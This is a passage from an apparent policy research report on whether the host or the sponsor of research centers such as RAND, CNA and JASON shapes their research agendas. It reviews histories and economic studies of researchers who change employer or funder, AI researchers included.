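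Some of this history resembles current AI policy research. Camelot's planners, like the designers of Foretell, wanted to turn a broad political danger into something researchers could measure, and they promised results to both scholars and officials. The Pentagon's university audits of 2026, like its orders to SORO in 1965, changed the conditions of research without changing the host. But student protests did not drive Foretell or GovAI out of their universities, and neither program depended on classified contracts. A foundation paid for the forecasting program under all three of its hosts, whereas the Army both paid for Camelot and expected to use the results. SORO therefore had no other major funder to turn to when the Army tightened its rules.

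## Archives: new managers under the same government sponsor

SORO's records suggest that the Army shaped its research more than American University did. Research centers that changed managing organizations but kept their government sponsor provide a more direct test. Their studies should change with each new manager if the host matters most, and continue much as before if the sponsor does.

A manager here is the organization that holds the government contract. It usually employs the staff too, which makes it the program's host. RAND, the Navy's operations analysts and the White House's science policy center have all changed managers while keeping their sponsor. JASON, a group of academic scientists who advise the government, has also changed managers, but it has twice lost its main sponsor while keeping its manager.

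### RAND leaves Douglas Aircraft

RAND began as a project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company, under a 1946 contract with what soon became the US Air Force. The project's first report was about whether the United States could build a satellite. Rival aircraft makers disliked having a competitor advise the Air Force on future weapons, and Douglas worried that it was losing other contracts because of the project. In May 1948 RAND became an independent nonprofit. The Ford Foundation helped by lending it money and guaranteeing a bank loan, and the Air Force remained its sponsor.

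For the next decade, RAND still worked mostly on air power and nuclear war. It hired economists and other social scientists, but it had already held a conference in 1947, while it was still part of Douglas, to interest them in its work. Its main expansion into social policy came about 20 years after the separation, when new clients paid for it. New York City and RAND set up a joint institute in 1969 to study services such as firefighting, and in the 1970s the federal government funded a long experiment on health insurance. An aircraft company's subsidiary would probably not have won this work, so the separation made the expansion possible but did not cause it.

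Much of RAND's early research for the Air Force was secret, so a count of its public titles from the 1950s would probably overstate the share of mathematics and economics in its work.

### The Navy's analysts and their managers

In 1942 the physicist Philip Morse assembled a group of civilian scientists to help the US Navy find and sink German submarines. The group grew into the Center for Naval Analyses, an FFRDC that now belongs to a nonprofit called CNA. *The Story of CNA* (Boroughs 2017) lists five outside managers before CNA became independent in 1990. CNA published the book, so its dates and examples are more useful than its claim that CNA's approach "never wavers".

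| Manager | Prominent work | Events and requests behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia University, 1942–45 | Submarine search, depth charges, defense against kamikazes | Second World War |
| MIT, 1945–62 | Air support, blockades, nuclear strikes | Korean War, Soviet nuclear weapons |
| Franklin Institute, 1962–67 | Cost studies, aircraft losses | Robert McNamara's budget reforms, Vietnam War |
| University of Rochester, 1967–83 | Aircraft losses, Soviet naval strategy, military recruiting | Vietnam War, Soviet naval growth, end of the draft |
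| Hudson Institute, 1983–90 | Air defense, electronic warfare, reserve forces | New ships, plans to rely more on reservists |
| Independent, from 1990 | Gulf War, air traffic, China | War with Iraq, pressure on the Navy's budget |

Several of the largest changes came in the middle of a manager's term. MIT managed the analysts for 17 years, during which atomic energy and guided missiles changed much of their work, according to CNA. Rochester was the manager when Admiral Elmo Zumwalt became head of the Navy in July 1970 and promised to produce a plan within 60 days to transform it. CNA's analysts briefed him on what the Navy could do. That year, naval intelligence also asked them to study Soviet operations, a nearly new subject for them, and the Navy gave CNA another 23 analysts, almost doubling its field program.

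The change in 1962 is harder to interpret because the Navy's analysts were reorganized as their management passed from MIT to the Franklin Institute. Four research groups merged into the Center for Naval Analyses, and political scientists began to work alongside mathematicians and physicists. But the political scientists came from two existing groups. The Navy had set up one and helped create the other in 1956, so the Franklin Institute probably had little to do with the new mix of subjects.

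Boroughs gives no reason for the changes of manager in 1962, 1967 or 1983. The 1967 change did not interrupt the main work of the time, which was studying how to protect aircraft over Vietnam. Analysts helped pilots refine ways to dodge a Soviet-made missile, and over three years its hit rate fell from one in 15 launches to one in 48.

The change to the Hudson Institute in 1983 is the best documented. Bell (1985), who was CNA's president under Hudson, describes it in *The Center for Naval Analyses*. Hudson reorganized the staff and recruited a board of overseers that included former secretaries of defense and state. Hudson also changed how CNA planned its studies. Every quarter, CNA drew up a plan for the next 12 months and negotiated it with the second-ranking officers of the Navy and Marine Corps. CNA could turn down projects it lacked the expertise for, and its Navy contract let it spend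 up to 15 percent of its resources on subjects it chose.

These changes in working rules were real, but the research subjects changed much less. A project on using electronic warfare to hide ships from enemy sensors began under Rochester in 1980 and continued under Hudson. By 1985 it had run 15 trials in major fleet exercises. Analysts also remained willing to disappoint the client. One study under Hudson concluded that the Navy would save little by moving ships into the reserves.

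Independence in 1990 had a larger effect. CNA's leaders had decided that outside managers, who were supposed to provide stability, were causing instability. CNA had worked for the Labor Department in the 1970s, but each contract had to go through the Navy, and none of that work lasted through the 1990s. As an independent nonprofit, CNA could keep running the Navy's FFRDC and take on other clients separately. In 1991 it began studying US airspace capacity for the Federal Aviation Administration. By 2017 about a quarter of its analysts worked in a division for non-defense research.

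Much of the motive still came from the sponsor. The head of the Navy had warned CNA's new president, Robert Murray, that the budget for analysis would come under pressure, and Murray chose to find new clients rather than shrink CNA. He also wanted expertise on China, and in 1998 he hired a specialist to build a research group. Boroughs presents the China group as Murray's initiative, which makes it the best example in CNA's history of a host adding a research subject.

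Secrecy makes the break in 1990 look larger than it was. Morse's group wrote a book on search theory that stayed classified for more than a decade after the war, and CNA's 18-volume study of the Gulf War was also classified. Bell compared CNA's relationship with the Navy to a lawyer's with a client and said CNA did not exist "to broadcast its problems to the world at large". Reports on air traffic or schools are easier to publish, so a count of public titles would exaggerate the civilian share after independence.

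### The White House's science policy center

The Science and Technology Policy Institute is a federally funded research and development center that Congress created in the early 1990s, when many policymakers feared that American industry was losing its lead in technology. Its primary sponsor is the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. RAND managed it from 1992 until November 30, 2003, and described its work in *A Report to the President*.

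The institute changed subjects repeatedly under RAND. Its first study examined why American machine-tool makers had become less competitive. When the economy recovered in the mid-1990s, the White House office turned to computer networks, and the institute studied network security, new police technology and the cost of connecting schools. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it turned to counterterrorism and emergency response.

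Before RAND left, the sponsor also took more control over the choice of studies. The administration that took office in 2001 wanted help with more immediate concerns, and RAND reorganized the institute in 2002 to provide quick answers. That year RAND still worked out the agenda with the White House office and the National Science Foundation, which administered the contract. In 2003 the White House office directed the agenda, though RAND fitted in a few projects of its own, including one on a possible shortage of scientists and engineers.

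The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the Pentagon, replaced RAND on December 1, 2003, according to the National Science Foundation's *Master Government List of 36 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (2005). Neither the list nor RAND's report explains the change. IDA still runs the institute, and IDA's *About STPI* names the same primary sponsor, along with other clients such as NASA and the Pentagon's advanced research agency. IDA's *Science and Technology Policy Institute* describes work that includes evaluating programs and analyzing policy options, which could apply to almost any subject.

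The sponsor and purpose therefore show clearer continuity than the topics. The institute's turn toward short projects for the White House began under RAND, though someone who compared the institute in 2001 and 2005 might credit it to IDA. RAND and IDA are also similar hosts, since both are nonprofits with large defense contracts, so the change is a weak test of what a very different manager might do.

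Some of the institute's work was not published for reasons other than secrecy. RAND separated studies meant for publication from "analytic support", which went only to the client. If a sponsor asks for more analytic support and fewer studies, the institute will publish less even if its staff cover the same subjects.

### How JASON works

JASON began around 1960, when a group of academic scientists, mostly physicists, started spending part of their summers working on problems for the Pentagon. IDA managed it at first. SRI took over in 1973, and the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs FFRDCs, replaced SRI in 1981.

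JASON's managers have had less influence over its research than most hosts because its members work mainly as professors elsewhere. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a copy of a 2026 Pentagon notice, gives the number of members as about 70. The manager arranges at least four meetings a year, handles travel and security, and provides classified facilities. It also submits proposals for studies that government offices want to sponsor and coordinates the final reports.

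A study needs a government office to request it and pay for it. Steven Aftergood, who followed government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, said in Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* that the group prepared its reports "only because DoD asks for them and is prepared to pay". He called the reports purely advisory.

JASON's members choose new members themselves. In 2002 the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, which had long been JASON's main sponsor, proposed candidates. JASON refused to admit them, and DARPA ended its support. Another Pentagon research office took over as sponsor later that year, and MITRE remained the manager throughout. The dispute shows that a sponsor's power to withdraw its money did not let it decide who wrote the reports.

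JASON's research subjects have followed its sponsors more closely than its managers. In the 1960s, with Pentagon money, the group worked on missile defense and on an electronic barrier against North Vietnamese supply routes. In 1979, when SRI managed it, JASON published an early study of carbon dioxide and climate. The Department of Energy, created two years before, had sponsored the study. Under MITRE, JASON continued to advise on nuclear weapons. It pushed for the United States to sign a treaty banning nuclear tests, according to a 2006 history cited in Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019).

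### JASON's 2017 study of AI

The Pentagon's research and engineering office sponsored JASON's study of AI, which appeared in January 2017. The study reviewed the state of AI research and how the Defense Department might use it. The Federation of American Scientists published an account of the report the same month.

JASON distinguished AI that performs particular tasks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would pursue long-term goals as people do. It concluded that AGI was not advancing quickly and that public fears about it did not match the main direction of research. It said existing weapons with some autonomy were "not even a small step" toward machines that set their own goals. JASON also criticized the Pentagon's term "autonomous weapons" because it could suggest free will in machines that only follow complicated rules.

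JASON's main worry was reliability. Neural networks could fail in ways that engineers did not understand, and researchers had paid little systematic attention to whether anyone could maintain, debug or attack the systems. JASON doubted that the usual methods for verifying software would work on them. It called this a potential roadblock to military use, especially in lethal systems, where someone must be accountable for mistakes.

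Based on this diagnosis, JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* recommends that the department invest in basic AI research, help create a discipline of AI engineering, spend only modestly on AGI and put more into AI that assists people. It also recommends that the department label its large data sets, save data from operations for later research, give researchers shared access to computing power and look for uses of AI in small embedded devices.

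The judgment about AGI soon became dated, as general-purpose language models were among the fastest-moving parts of the field within six years. The concern about reliability held up much better. Both outcomes may be partly due to the study's evidence, since JASON heard only unclassified briefings, mostly from academics, and did not review the department's own development programs.

The sponsor's influence is clearest in the study's scope. The recommendations all concern what the department should fund, build or keep. The report called soldiers losing their jobs to machines "a benefit, not an economic or social harm". The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, agreed with JASON that existential threats were unlikely in the near term but told Motherboard that the world needed a treaty on autonomous weapons. A study of investment for the Pentagon was unlikely to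 propose one. But the narrow question did not produce a flattering answer, because JASON was free to tell its sponsor that the technology might be unfit for some of the uses it had in mind.

### The Pentagon ends JASON's contract

In April 2019 the Pentagon confirmed that it was ending its long-standing agreement for JASON's advice, though it did not rule out asking the group for help later. JASON's vice chair, Ellen Williams, warned that the group might effectively disband after its spring meeting, according to International Business Times' *Will JASON Group Find New Sponsors After Pentagon Ends Academics' Contract*. The Pentagon said it no longer needed the advice, but JASON's head, Russell Hemley, replied that other agencies still did. The Federation of American Scientists reported that even insiders found the department's reasoning obscure.

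The decision could also cut off other agencies' access to JASON, because they ordered their studies through the Pentagon's contract with MITRE. On May 3 a group of lawmakers from both parties and both houses of Congress asked the Pentagon to help find a permanent solution, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons, kept the group going in June by giving MITRE an eight-month, $5 million contract to support JASON, according to Exchange Monitor. The money covered three studies, on cybersecurity, the detection of nuclear explosions at high altitude, and the aging of plutonium pits, which form the cores of nuclear weapons. In January 2020 the agency extended the contract for up to a year so that JASON could finish the studies, Defense Daily reported. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA Renews JASON Contract*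 adds that the Pentagon was by then trying to restore its old arrangement.

The rescue is useful evidence because the manager stayed the same while the main sponsor changed. All three studies suited the new sponsor, but this does not prove that JASON changed direction, since it was already working for the NNSA before the cancellation and had studied plutonium aging years earlier. JASON had expected to spend the summer of 2019 on requests from many agencies, but with fewer able to pay, its program narrowed to the needs of one.

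The Pentagon later resumed its support. Its current contract with MITRE dates from fiscal 2021, according to the contract number, and expires on August 27, 2026, according to the 2026 notice. In May 2026 the department asked for expressions of interest in the next contract and said it intended to accept only FFRDCs and UARCs, because it needed unbiased research. MITRE could still qualify through the FFRDCs it runs. HigherGov (2026) lists a separate order under the existing contract, worth up to $7.0 million, for MITRE to support JASON from March 1, 2026 to February 28, 2027. The order runs past the contract's expiration, so a new manager might not have to take over until early 2027.

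Moving JASON from MITRE to a university would be a good test of how much its manager matters, provided the Pentagon remained the sponsor. The type of center could also matter, since the Pentagon oversees UARCs more loosely than FFRDCs.

Any such test would have to account for secret reports. The AI study is public and drew on unclassified briefings, so it is easier to discuss than much of JASON's other work but may not be typical of it. If a new manager had better facilities for classified work, JASON might release fewer public reports for that reason alone.

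### The weight of manager and sponsor

In these cases, the sponsor's needs and the events it faced explain changes in research topics better than the manager does. The Navy's analysts kept their projects when Hudson replaced Rochester, and the White House changed its institute's agenda while RAND was still in charge. Managers had more effect on procedures, such as how often staff revised a study plan and who sat on the board.

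Selection may explain part of this result, since a sponsor that can choose or replace a manager has little reason to pick one that would resist its priorities. The cases therefore show that managers had limited influence where one government client supplied most of the money and could take the contract elsewhere, but not that hosts are weak in general. Oxford, for example, kept FHI from fully using a large foundation grant.

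RAND in 1948 and CNA in 1990 are the strongest evidence that the host matters. Both became independent nonprofits that could accept new clients, and both eventually moved into civilian subjects, though RAND took about two decades. But the new subjects mostly came with new sources of money. The main exception is CNA's China group, which CNA's president wanted before any client is known to have asked for it. An AI policy program that joins a defense center may therefore be affected more by the center's rules on outside money than by its reputation or preferred subjects.

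## Statistical studies: what happens when researchers change employer or funder

The histories of RAND, CNA and JASON show the order in which managers, sponsors and subjects changed, but not how much a center's research would have changed if it had kept its old manager. Economists try to estimate what would have happened without a change by comparing researchers who changed employer or funder with similar colleagues who did not, using large samples. The best of these studies cover computer scientists, biologists and engineers, so applying their results to policy analysts requires some care.

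### Difference in differences

Economists call a before-and-after comparison with a control group "difference in differences". In an invented example, a program moves to a new host, and the share of its reports about defense rises from 30 percent in the two years before the move to 55 percent in the two years after. The control group, similar programs that did not move, also writes more about defense over the same period.

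| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that moved | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| Similar programs that stayed | 30% | 45% | 15 points |

The estimated effect of the move is the difference between the two changes:

effect = (program after − program before) − (others after − others before)

effect = (55 − 30) − (45 − 30) = 10 percentage points.

The 15 points that all the programs share probably come from something that affected the whole field, such as a war or a new interest among funders. In a simple before-and-after comparison, all 25 points would have appeared to come from the new host.

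The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the move, the program's share would have risen by the same 15 points as everyone else's. The two groups can start at different levels. Economists usually test the assumption by checking whether the groups' shares changed at the same rate before the move.

Selection breaks this assumption. Suppose that in the two years before the table begins, the program's defense share was 20 percent and the other programs' share was 25 percent. The program's share was already rising faster than the others', by 5 points every two years. If that had continued, the program would have reached 50 percent without moving, and the host's effect would be 5 points instead of 10. An economist can subtract the earlier trend this way only by assuming that it would have continued.

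The move can also change the control group, for example if the new host hires analysts from the comparison programs or its sponsor starts funding those programs. The estimated effect will then probably be too small.

### Moves from one university to another

Moving between hosts of the same kind seems to change research very little. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) tracks professors' work before and after a move and corrects for each person's earlier trend. Their output and citations stayed close to that trend. Disruptiveness, which measures whether later papers cite a work instead of the older papers it built on, did not change noticeably either.

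The result for novelty is slightly less certain. If moves had no effect, chance would produce differences at least as large as the observed ones about 9 percent of the time. But the differences were very small. The clearest change was in who the professors worked with. Three years after the move, the share of new collaborators was about 1.8 percentage points higher than in the year before it.

This fits the history of the White House's science policy institute, which changed little when one defense-oriented nonprofit replaced another. It is weaker evidence about topics, because a scholar could switch from arms control to privacy and write equally novel papers on both.

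### AI researchers who leave universities for companies

Many AI researchers have moved from universities to companies, which are very different institutions. In an early study of these moves, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues matched each researcher who moved with a similar one who did not. The movers' citation rank rose by about 5 points, then fell a little every year. The study left changes of topic to future work. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), by Jurowetzki, Hain and other colleagues, found that the movers' research tended to become less novel and have less impact. The movers were disproportionately young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions.

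The best recent evidence comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which links the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to payroll records at the US Census Bureau. Its main analysis compares researchers who left academia for industry between 2004 and 2018 with researchers who moved from one academic job to another. Both groups changed jobs, which removes one source of selection bias, the difference between researchers who are willing to move and those who aren't.

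Three years after the move, researchers who had gone to industry were 30 percentage points less likely to publish a paper in a given year. They wrote about 65 percent fewer papers than the comparison group's trend would predict (roughly 57 to 71 percent, based on the standard error). Their patents rose to about six times the expected number, but this estimate is much less precise, with a range of about 2 to 18 times, because they had averaged only 0.06 patents a year before the move.

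The two groups' publishing had not diverged noticeably before the moves, which is reassuring. But someone who is tired of writing papers may take a company job for that reason, and this would not show up in the earlier trend. Akcigit and colleagues also left out the last year before each move, since people may work differently while they look for a job or negotiate. A study of policy programs should likewise leave out the period of talks with a new host.

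They count every employer outside higher education as "industry." An AI researcher who left a university for RAND would presumably count as moving to industry, though such people must be a tiny part of the sample. The academic group is mixed too, because about 11.5 percent of AI researchers whose main job was in academia between 2017 and 2021 had a second job outside it.

The finding that publishing falls probably applies fairly well to policy research. A defense center, like a company, often has reasons to keep results private, and its staff can succeed without publishing. But a company that hires a professor becomes the host, the funder and usually the main user of the research. The estimates therefore combine the effects of these roles, which different organizations sometimes hold in AI policy research.

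### Changes of subject after a move

The census study did not measure research topics. An older paper, *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger and colleagues, 2020), examined them more directly by analyzing the text of AI preprints, which are papers posted before a journal or conference accepts them. It found that the range of themes in AI research had stopped growing. Research involving companies was less diverse and more influential than academic research. Private-sector researchers specialized in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods, on AI's social and ethical implications, and on uses such as health care.

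The 2020 study compares organizations, not the same people before and after a move. If a company hires only deep learning specialists, its papers will look narrow even if none of those researchers ever changes subject. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) also reports that industrial AI research focuses on fewer tasks and methods, but it bases this on earlier work, including the 2020 study, so it does not independently confirm that study's finding.

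*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared academic, industry and mixed teams. It found that academic work was more likely to be novel, while industry work had more impact. This comparison has the same limit, because the people in the teams may have differed from the start.

Data on individual careers became available in 2026, when *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu) matched about 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences with their online job histories. The paper compared researchers who joined Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM with researchers who took tenure-track university jobs, and followed both groups for five years before and after the move.

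Five years after joining one of the six firms, researchers published about 57 percent fewer papers a year relative to the tenure-track group. Their AI papers fell by about 46 percent and their papers in other areas of computer science by about 65 percent. A researcher who would otherwise have written two AI papers and two other papers would be expected to write 1.08 and 0.70 after the move. AI's share of the researcher's public work would rise from 50 to 61 percent even though the number of AI papers nearly halved. Whether the researcher appears to be moving toward AI or away from it therefore depends on whether a reader looks at shares or totals.

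Before the move, the researchers who would join the six firms were already increasing their AI output faster than the others. The firms may have picked people whose output was rising, or the researchers may have written more AI papers to get hired. Miserocchi and colleagues point out that the first explanation would make their estimate of the loss too small and the second would make it too large. For papers outside AI, the two groups had followed roughly parallel trends before the move, so the 65 percent figure is more reliable.

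The researchers' remaining public work also changed. After joining the firms, they became relatively more likely to write AI papers that ranked in the most-cited tenth, and less likely to write such papers in other areas. This supports the idea that companies draw research toward their interests. It is weaker evidence on whether social questions are neglected, because the study's category for security, privacy and society also includes computational biology and data visualization, and a fall in that category could come from any of these fields.

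The same three economists also measured selection directly. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, publishes its referees' ratings of both accepted and rejected papers. Decisions on papers with middling ratings depend partly on luck. When another AI conference sent papers to a second editor in 2014, the second editor rejected 60 percent of those the first had accepted. The economists compared accepted authors with rejected ones, giving more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in ratings, careers and background. An acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to one of the six firms by about 3 percentage points a year later, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years.

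Companies were therefore choosing people partly for their existing AI publications. Similarly, a defense center may recruit a program for its reports on military AI, and those earlier reports are not evidence that the center changed the program. An investigator could use the same weighting to compare the programs a host accepted with those it turned down.

### Changes of funder at the same university

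A university researcher whose grant ends usually stays at the same university and looks for new funding. This makes it easier to separate the effect of a funder from that of a host.

In *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), Tania Babina, Alex Xi He and colleagues studied large, temporary cuts in federal funding for narrow fields of research at 22 US universities. They linked individual grants, using data from the organization IRIS, to census data on careers, patents and publications (IRIS, 2023). An earlier stage of the project covered more than 235,000 people who received research support between 2001 and 2016 (National Bureau of Economic Research, *Are Federal and Private Research Funding Substitutes?*). The federal government provided 82 percent of their funding and private sources 11 percent.

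Researchers whose fields lost federal money published less and started fewer high-tech companies, but patented more. Private funding partly replaced the federal money. The cuts were temporary, but their effects on individual researchers lasted. Each cut hit a whole field, so a researcher's own choices are unlikely to have caused it. This makes the design much stronger than comparing researchers who chose different funders.

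Like AI researchers who joined companies, these researchers published fewer papers and produced more patents, even though they stayed at universities. Some of the apparent effect of working at a company may therefore come from being funded by one. The sizes of the effects aren't comparable, however, and the cuts also left some people with less money overall, which could reduce publishing by itself.

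Policy analysts rarely patent anything. Their nearest equivalent is perhaps a report that only the client may read, since the client benefits from it and outsiders can't use it. If a university program replaced a lost foundation grant with contracts, this study suggests that it would produce fewer public reports and more private ones, even if its host stayed the same. This is only an analogy and can't replace data on policy programs.

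In *The effect of government contracting on academic research*, Goldfarb (2008) studied a case closer to defense work. He followed 221 university researchers who had funding from NASA's aerospace engineering program in 1981. By 1988, 79 percent of them had left the program. Those who stayed tended to lose academic reputation, which he measured by publications and citations. He suggests that this pushed researchers to look for less restrictive funding.

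The engineers with the best academic prospects may have been the ones who left, because they could find other grants, and this would make NASA's money look more harmful than it was. Goldfarb used a statistical model of who left to correct for this, but any such model depends on assumptions about why people stay or leave. The sample is also small and comes from one program more than 40 years ago. His measure of success leaves out whatever NASA learned from the work, and for a policy program with a defense sponsor, being useful to the sponsor is much of the purpose.

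Even so, turnover on that scale could change a policy program's topics through departures alone.

### Open-ended funding for individual scientists

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private research organization, with biologists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. HHMI gives scientists long-term funding and lets them change direction. NIH uses shorter review cycles, sets deliverables in advance and is quicker to end support after a failure.

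According to the website Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009), researchers identified 73 scientists who won Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) support in 1993, 1994 or 1995 and tracked their work through 2006. They compared these scientists with similarly accomplished ones who had National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants, using difference in differences and giving more weight to NIH scientists whose records made them look like probable HHMI choices. The HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate. Their research topics also changed in ways that suggest they explored new lines of work.

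A review on the blog Nintil called the effect huge and "perhaps too good to be true". HHMI supports a small elite, and its selectors may have seen promise that publication records don't capture, in which case some of the difference would have appeared under any funder. The scientists gained prestige as well as freedom, and the study can't easily separate the effects of the two. The reviewer added that Azoulay was unsure how well the model would work on a larger scale.

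This supports the hope that gifts will make policy researchers more adventurous than contracts do, but only if the person who chooses the research questions is given the freedom. HHMI gives it to individual scientists, whereas most of Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND gave it to RAND's president.

### The cost of redirecting researchers

A funder that wants work on a new subject can also offer money for it. The NIH does this through requests for applications, which invite proposals on a stated topic. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data on these requests to estimate how much money it takes to make scientists change direction. According to the American Economic Association, which published the study, scientists responded much more to requests close to their existing work.

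Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) gives a figure from an earlier draft. Moving a scientist's direction by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small difference, took a four-fold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. If "four-fold" means the money quadrupled, the starting point was about $330,000 a year. The published summary gives no dollar figure and describes the amount only as substantial.

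Funders can still shape a field when the switching cost is high. If a sponsor offers money for work on military AI, most applicants will already study something close to it. The sponsor gets the research it wants by choosing among them and leaving out people whose subjects are far away. The field's output changes even though almost nobody has changed subject, so a study that followed only individuals would miss most of the effect.

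Hiring can do the same inside one institution. RAND's use of foundation money fits this pattern, since much of it went to new fellowships and centers. That was probably easier than persuading its specialists in military pay to study engineered pandemics. This suggests that a new host will change a program faster by hiring people than by changing the preferences of those already there.

The figure of $1 million a year comes from biology and shouldn't be used as the price of redirecting a policy analyst. A biologist who changes subject may need new equipment, materials and trained staff, while an analyst mostly needs time to read and people to interview. Analysts face obstacles too, such as lost contacts, a reputation that doesn't transfer and sometimes a long wait for a security clearance.

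Redirecting research can be worth the cost. In the draft, Myers judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research quite similar. In the published version, he concluded that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost of the research. Research can therefore be good even when a sponsor influences its topic, though neither version measures the value of the questions scientists dropped.

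### The wider evidence on sponsors

Single studies of NASA or the NIH could reflect the habits of one agency. Alice Fabbri and colleagues looked for a more general pattern in a 2018 scoping review, which maps existing research on a subject instead of pooling it into one estimate. They found 36 articles on how corporate sponsors influence research agendas. Nineteen of these showed that industry favors questions about products and activities it can sell, according to Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion*.

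Of the other 17 articles, seven examined companies' internal documents and ten used surveys and interviews. None of them tried and failed to find the same thing. The consistency is impressive because the articles cover several industries and kinds of evidence. According to the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018), the industries include tobacco, drugs, food, mining, chemicals and alcohol, and some of their tactics steered research away from the questions most relevant to public health.

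But the 19 studies compared research with different sponsors at one point in time. They show that company-funded research tends to be on marketable topics, without showing how often the money changed a researcher's plans. For example, a food company that wants a study of a single nutrient can find a scientist who already studies it.

Evidence on whether company ties change academics' research agendas is less consistent. The introduction to *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites some studies that found a bias toward private needs and others that found no significant bias. Both sets of studies relied on surveys, interviews or case studies. Researchers may not notice outside influences on their own agendas, which is a good reason to measure the topics they study as well as ask them.

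Governments are a better parallel for defense sponsors than food companies are. ESWI's *How governments influence public health research* describes a separate scoping review of government influence, prompted by the concern that official involvement can lead research away from academic practices. But much of the research by public health agencies is meant for the public, whereas defense sponsors have legitimate reasons for secrecy that a health department seldom has.

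### Small samples and missing reports

Economists can study thousands of job changes in census data, but a policy program may produce only ten reports a year. A sample that small can by itself make an estimate of the effect of changing hosts almost useless.

In the invented example, suppose the program published 20 reports before the move and 20 after, so its defense reports rose from 6 to 11. Suppose five similar programs together published 100 reports in each period. If the reports are independent, the standard error of the 10-point estimate is about 17 points, and the 95 percent range runs from −22 to 42. The data are consistent with the host strongly encouraging defense work, discouraging it, or having no effect.

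For that range to exclude zero, the program would need about 210 reports in each period, with the comparison programs growing in proportion. At ten reports a year, that would take 21 years on each side of the move. The five extra defense reports could still be very informative if their prefaces named a new sponsor who had asked for them. Records and interviews therefore remain important when the statistics are weak.

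Restricted reports cause a worse problem, because they can reverse the result. Suppose all 20 of the program's earlier reports are public, but 8 of its 11 later defense reports are restricted. The public list then contains 12 later reports, 3 of them about defense, so the defense share appears to fall from 30 to 25 percent. The other programs' defense share still rises from 30 to 45 percent, so difference in differences gives an effect of −20 percentage points instead of 10. A larger sample of public reports would make this wrong estimate look more precise without correcting it.

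Output is also harder to count in policy work than in science. A conference paper is a fairly standard unit, but a policy program may spend a month on a long report, a private briefing or testimony to Congress. If a new host prefers briefings, a count of reports will fall even if staff do just as much work. Hours of staff time by subject would be a better measure, and many contract research organizations already record hours to bill clients.

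The topic counts for the forecasting program have most of these weaknesses, so they cannot support an estimate of the host's effect.

### A dataset for AI policy programs

A direct study would need the same records for many programs in every year. It should include programs that moved, programs that stayed and, if possible, programs that a host considered and rejected.

| Record | Why it matters | Possible source |
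|---|---|---|
| Host, sponsor and main users | Dates each change separately | Annual reports, contracts |
| Each funder's share, and whether it was a gift or a contract | Separates the funder from the host | Grant databases, tax filings |
| First serious talks with a new host | Reveals changes in anticipation of a move | Emails, board minutes |
| Staff, with arrival and departure dates | Separates new hires from people who changed subject | Payroll records, online job histories |
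| Staff hours and all outputs by subject, including restricted work | Avoids the bias in public lists | Totals from hosts, defense report archives |
| Proposals that managers or funders rejected | May reveal undone science | Program files |

The simplest model for these data is

share = program + year + (a × new host) + (b × new funder) + error.

Here "share" is the fraction of a program's work on a given subject. The program term accounts for each program's usual interests, and the year term accounts for events that affect all programs. *a* is the estimated effect of a new kind of host, and *b* is the estimated effect of a new kind of funder. Researchers can separate these effects only if some programs change host or funder without changing the other. The forecasting program and GovAI changed hosts but kept their main funder, while JASON lost its main sponsor but kept its manager.

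Rerunning the model with only the staff who were present both before and after the move would show how much of the change came from hiring. The people who sort the work by subject should not know which host it came from, and should agree on their categories before they see any results. The analysis should also treat reports from the same program as related, because one director's enthusiasm can affect all of them.

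If every program had 20 reports from before its move and 20 from after, a study would need about 21 moves to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point effect. This estimate assumes that the reports are independent and that every move has the same effect, so the real number is probably higher. AI policy has far fewer well-documented moves than that. A researcher could add programs on nuclear weapons, energy or public health, but would then have to assume that hosts affect research in all these fields in similar ways.

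Hosts might be more willing to share totals for their restricted work than the titles of individual studies. A defense center could report that 40 percent of its analysts' hours went to military logistics without revealing what any study concluded. Some sponsors would refuse to share even totals, and the investigator would need to check whether those sponsors differed from the rest.

The dataset should also keep programs that closed. Miserocchi and colleagues included only people they could observe for five full years both before and after a job change, which is reasonable for computer scientists with long careers. The same rule would exclude the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which ended less than three years after RAND took it over. If programs that fit badly with their new hosts tend to close early, a study of only the programs that stayed open would miss the cases where the host mattered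 most.

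## Interviews and text analysis: security think tanks and AI researchers

Even a dataset that included rejected proposals would miss self-censorship, which interviews can sometimes uncover. A funder's influence may also be visible in documents written before the research begins, such as the Pentagon's calls for grant applications.

### Nuclear money at 45 think tanks

The interview study closest to AI policy is Egeland and Pelopidas's *No such thing as a free donation?*, which examined whether think tanks avoid criticizing nuclear deterrence partly because of who funds them.

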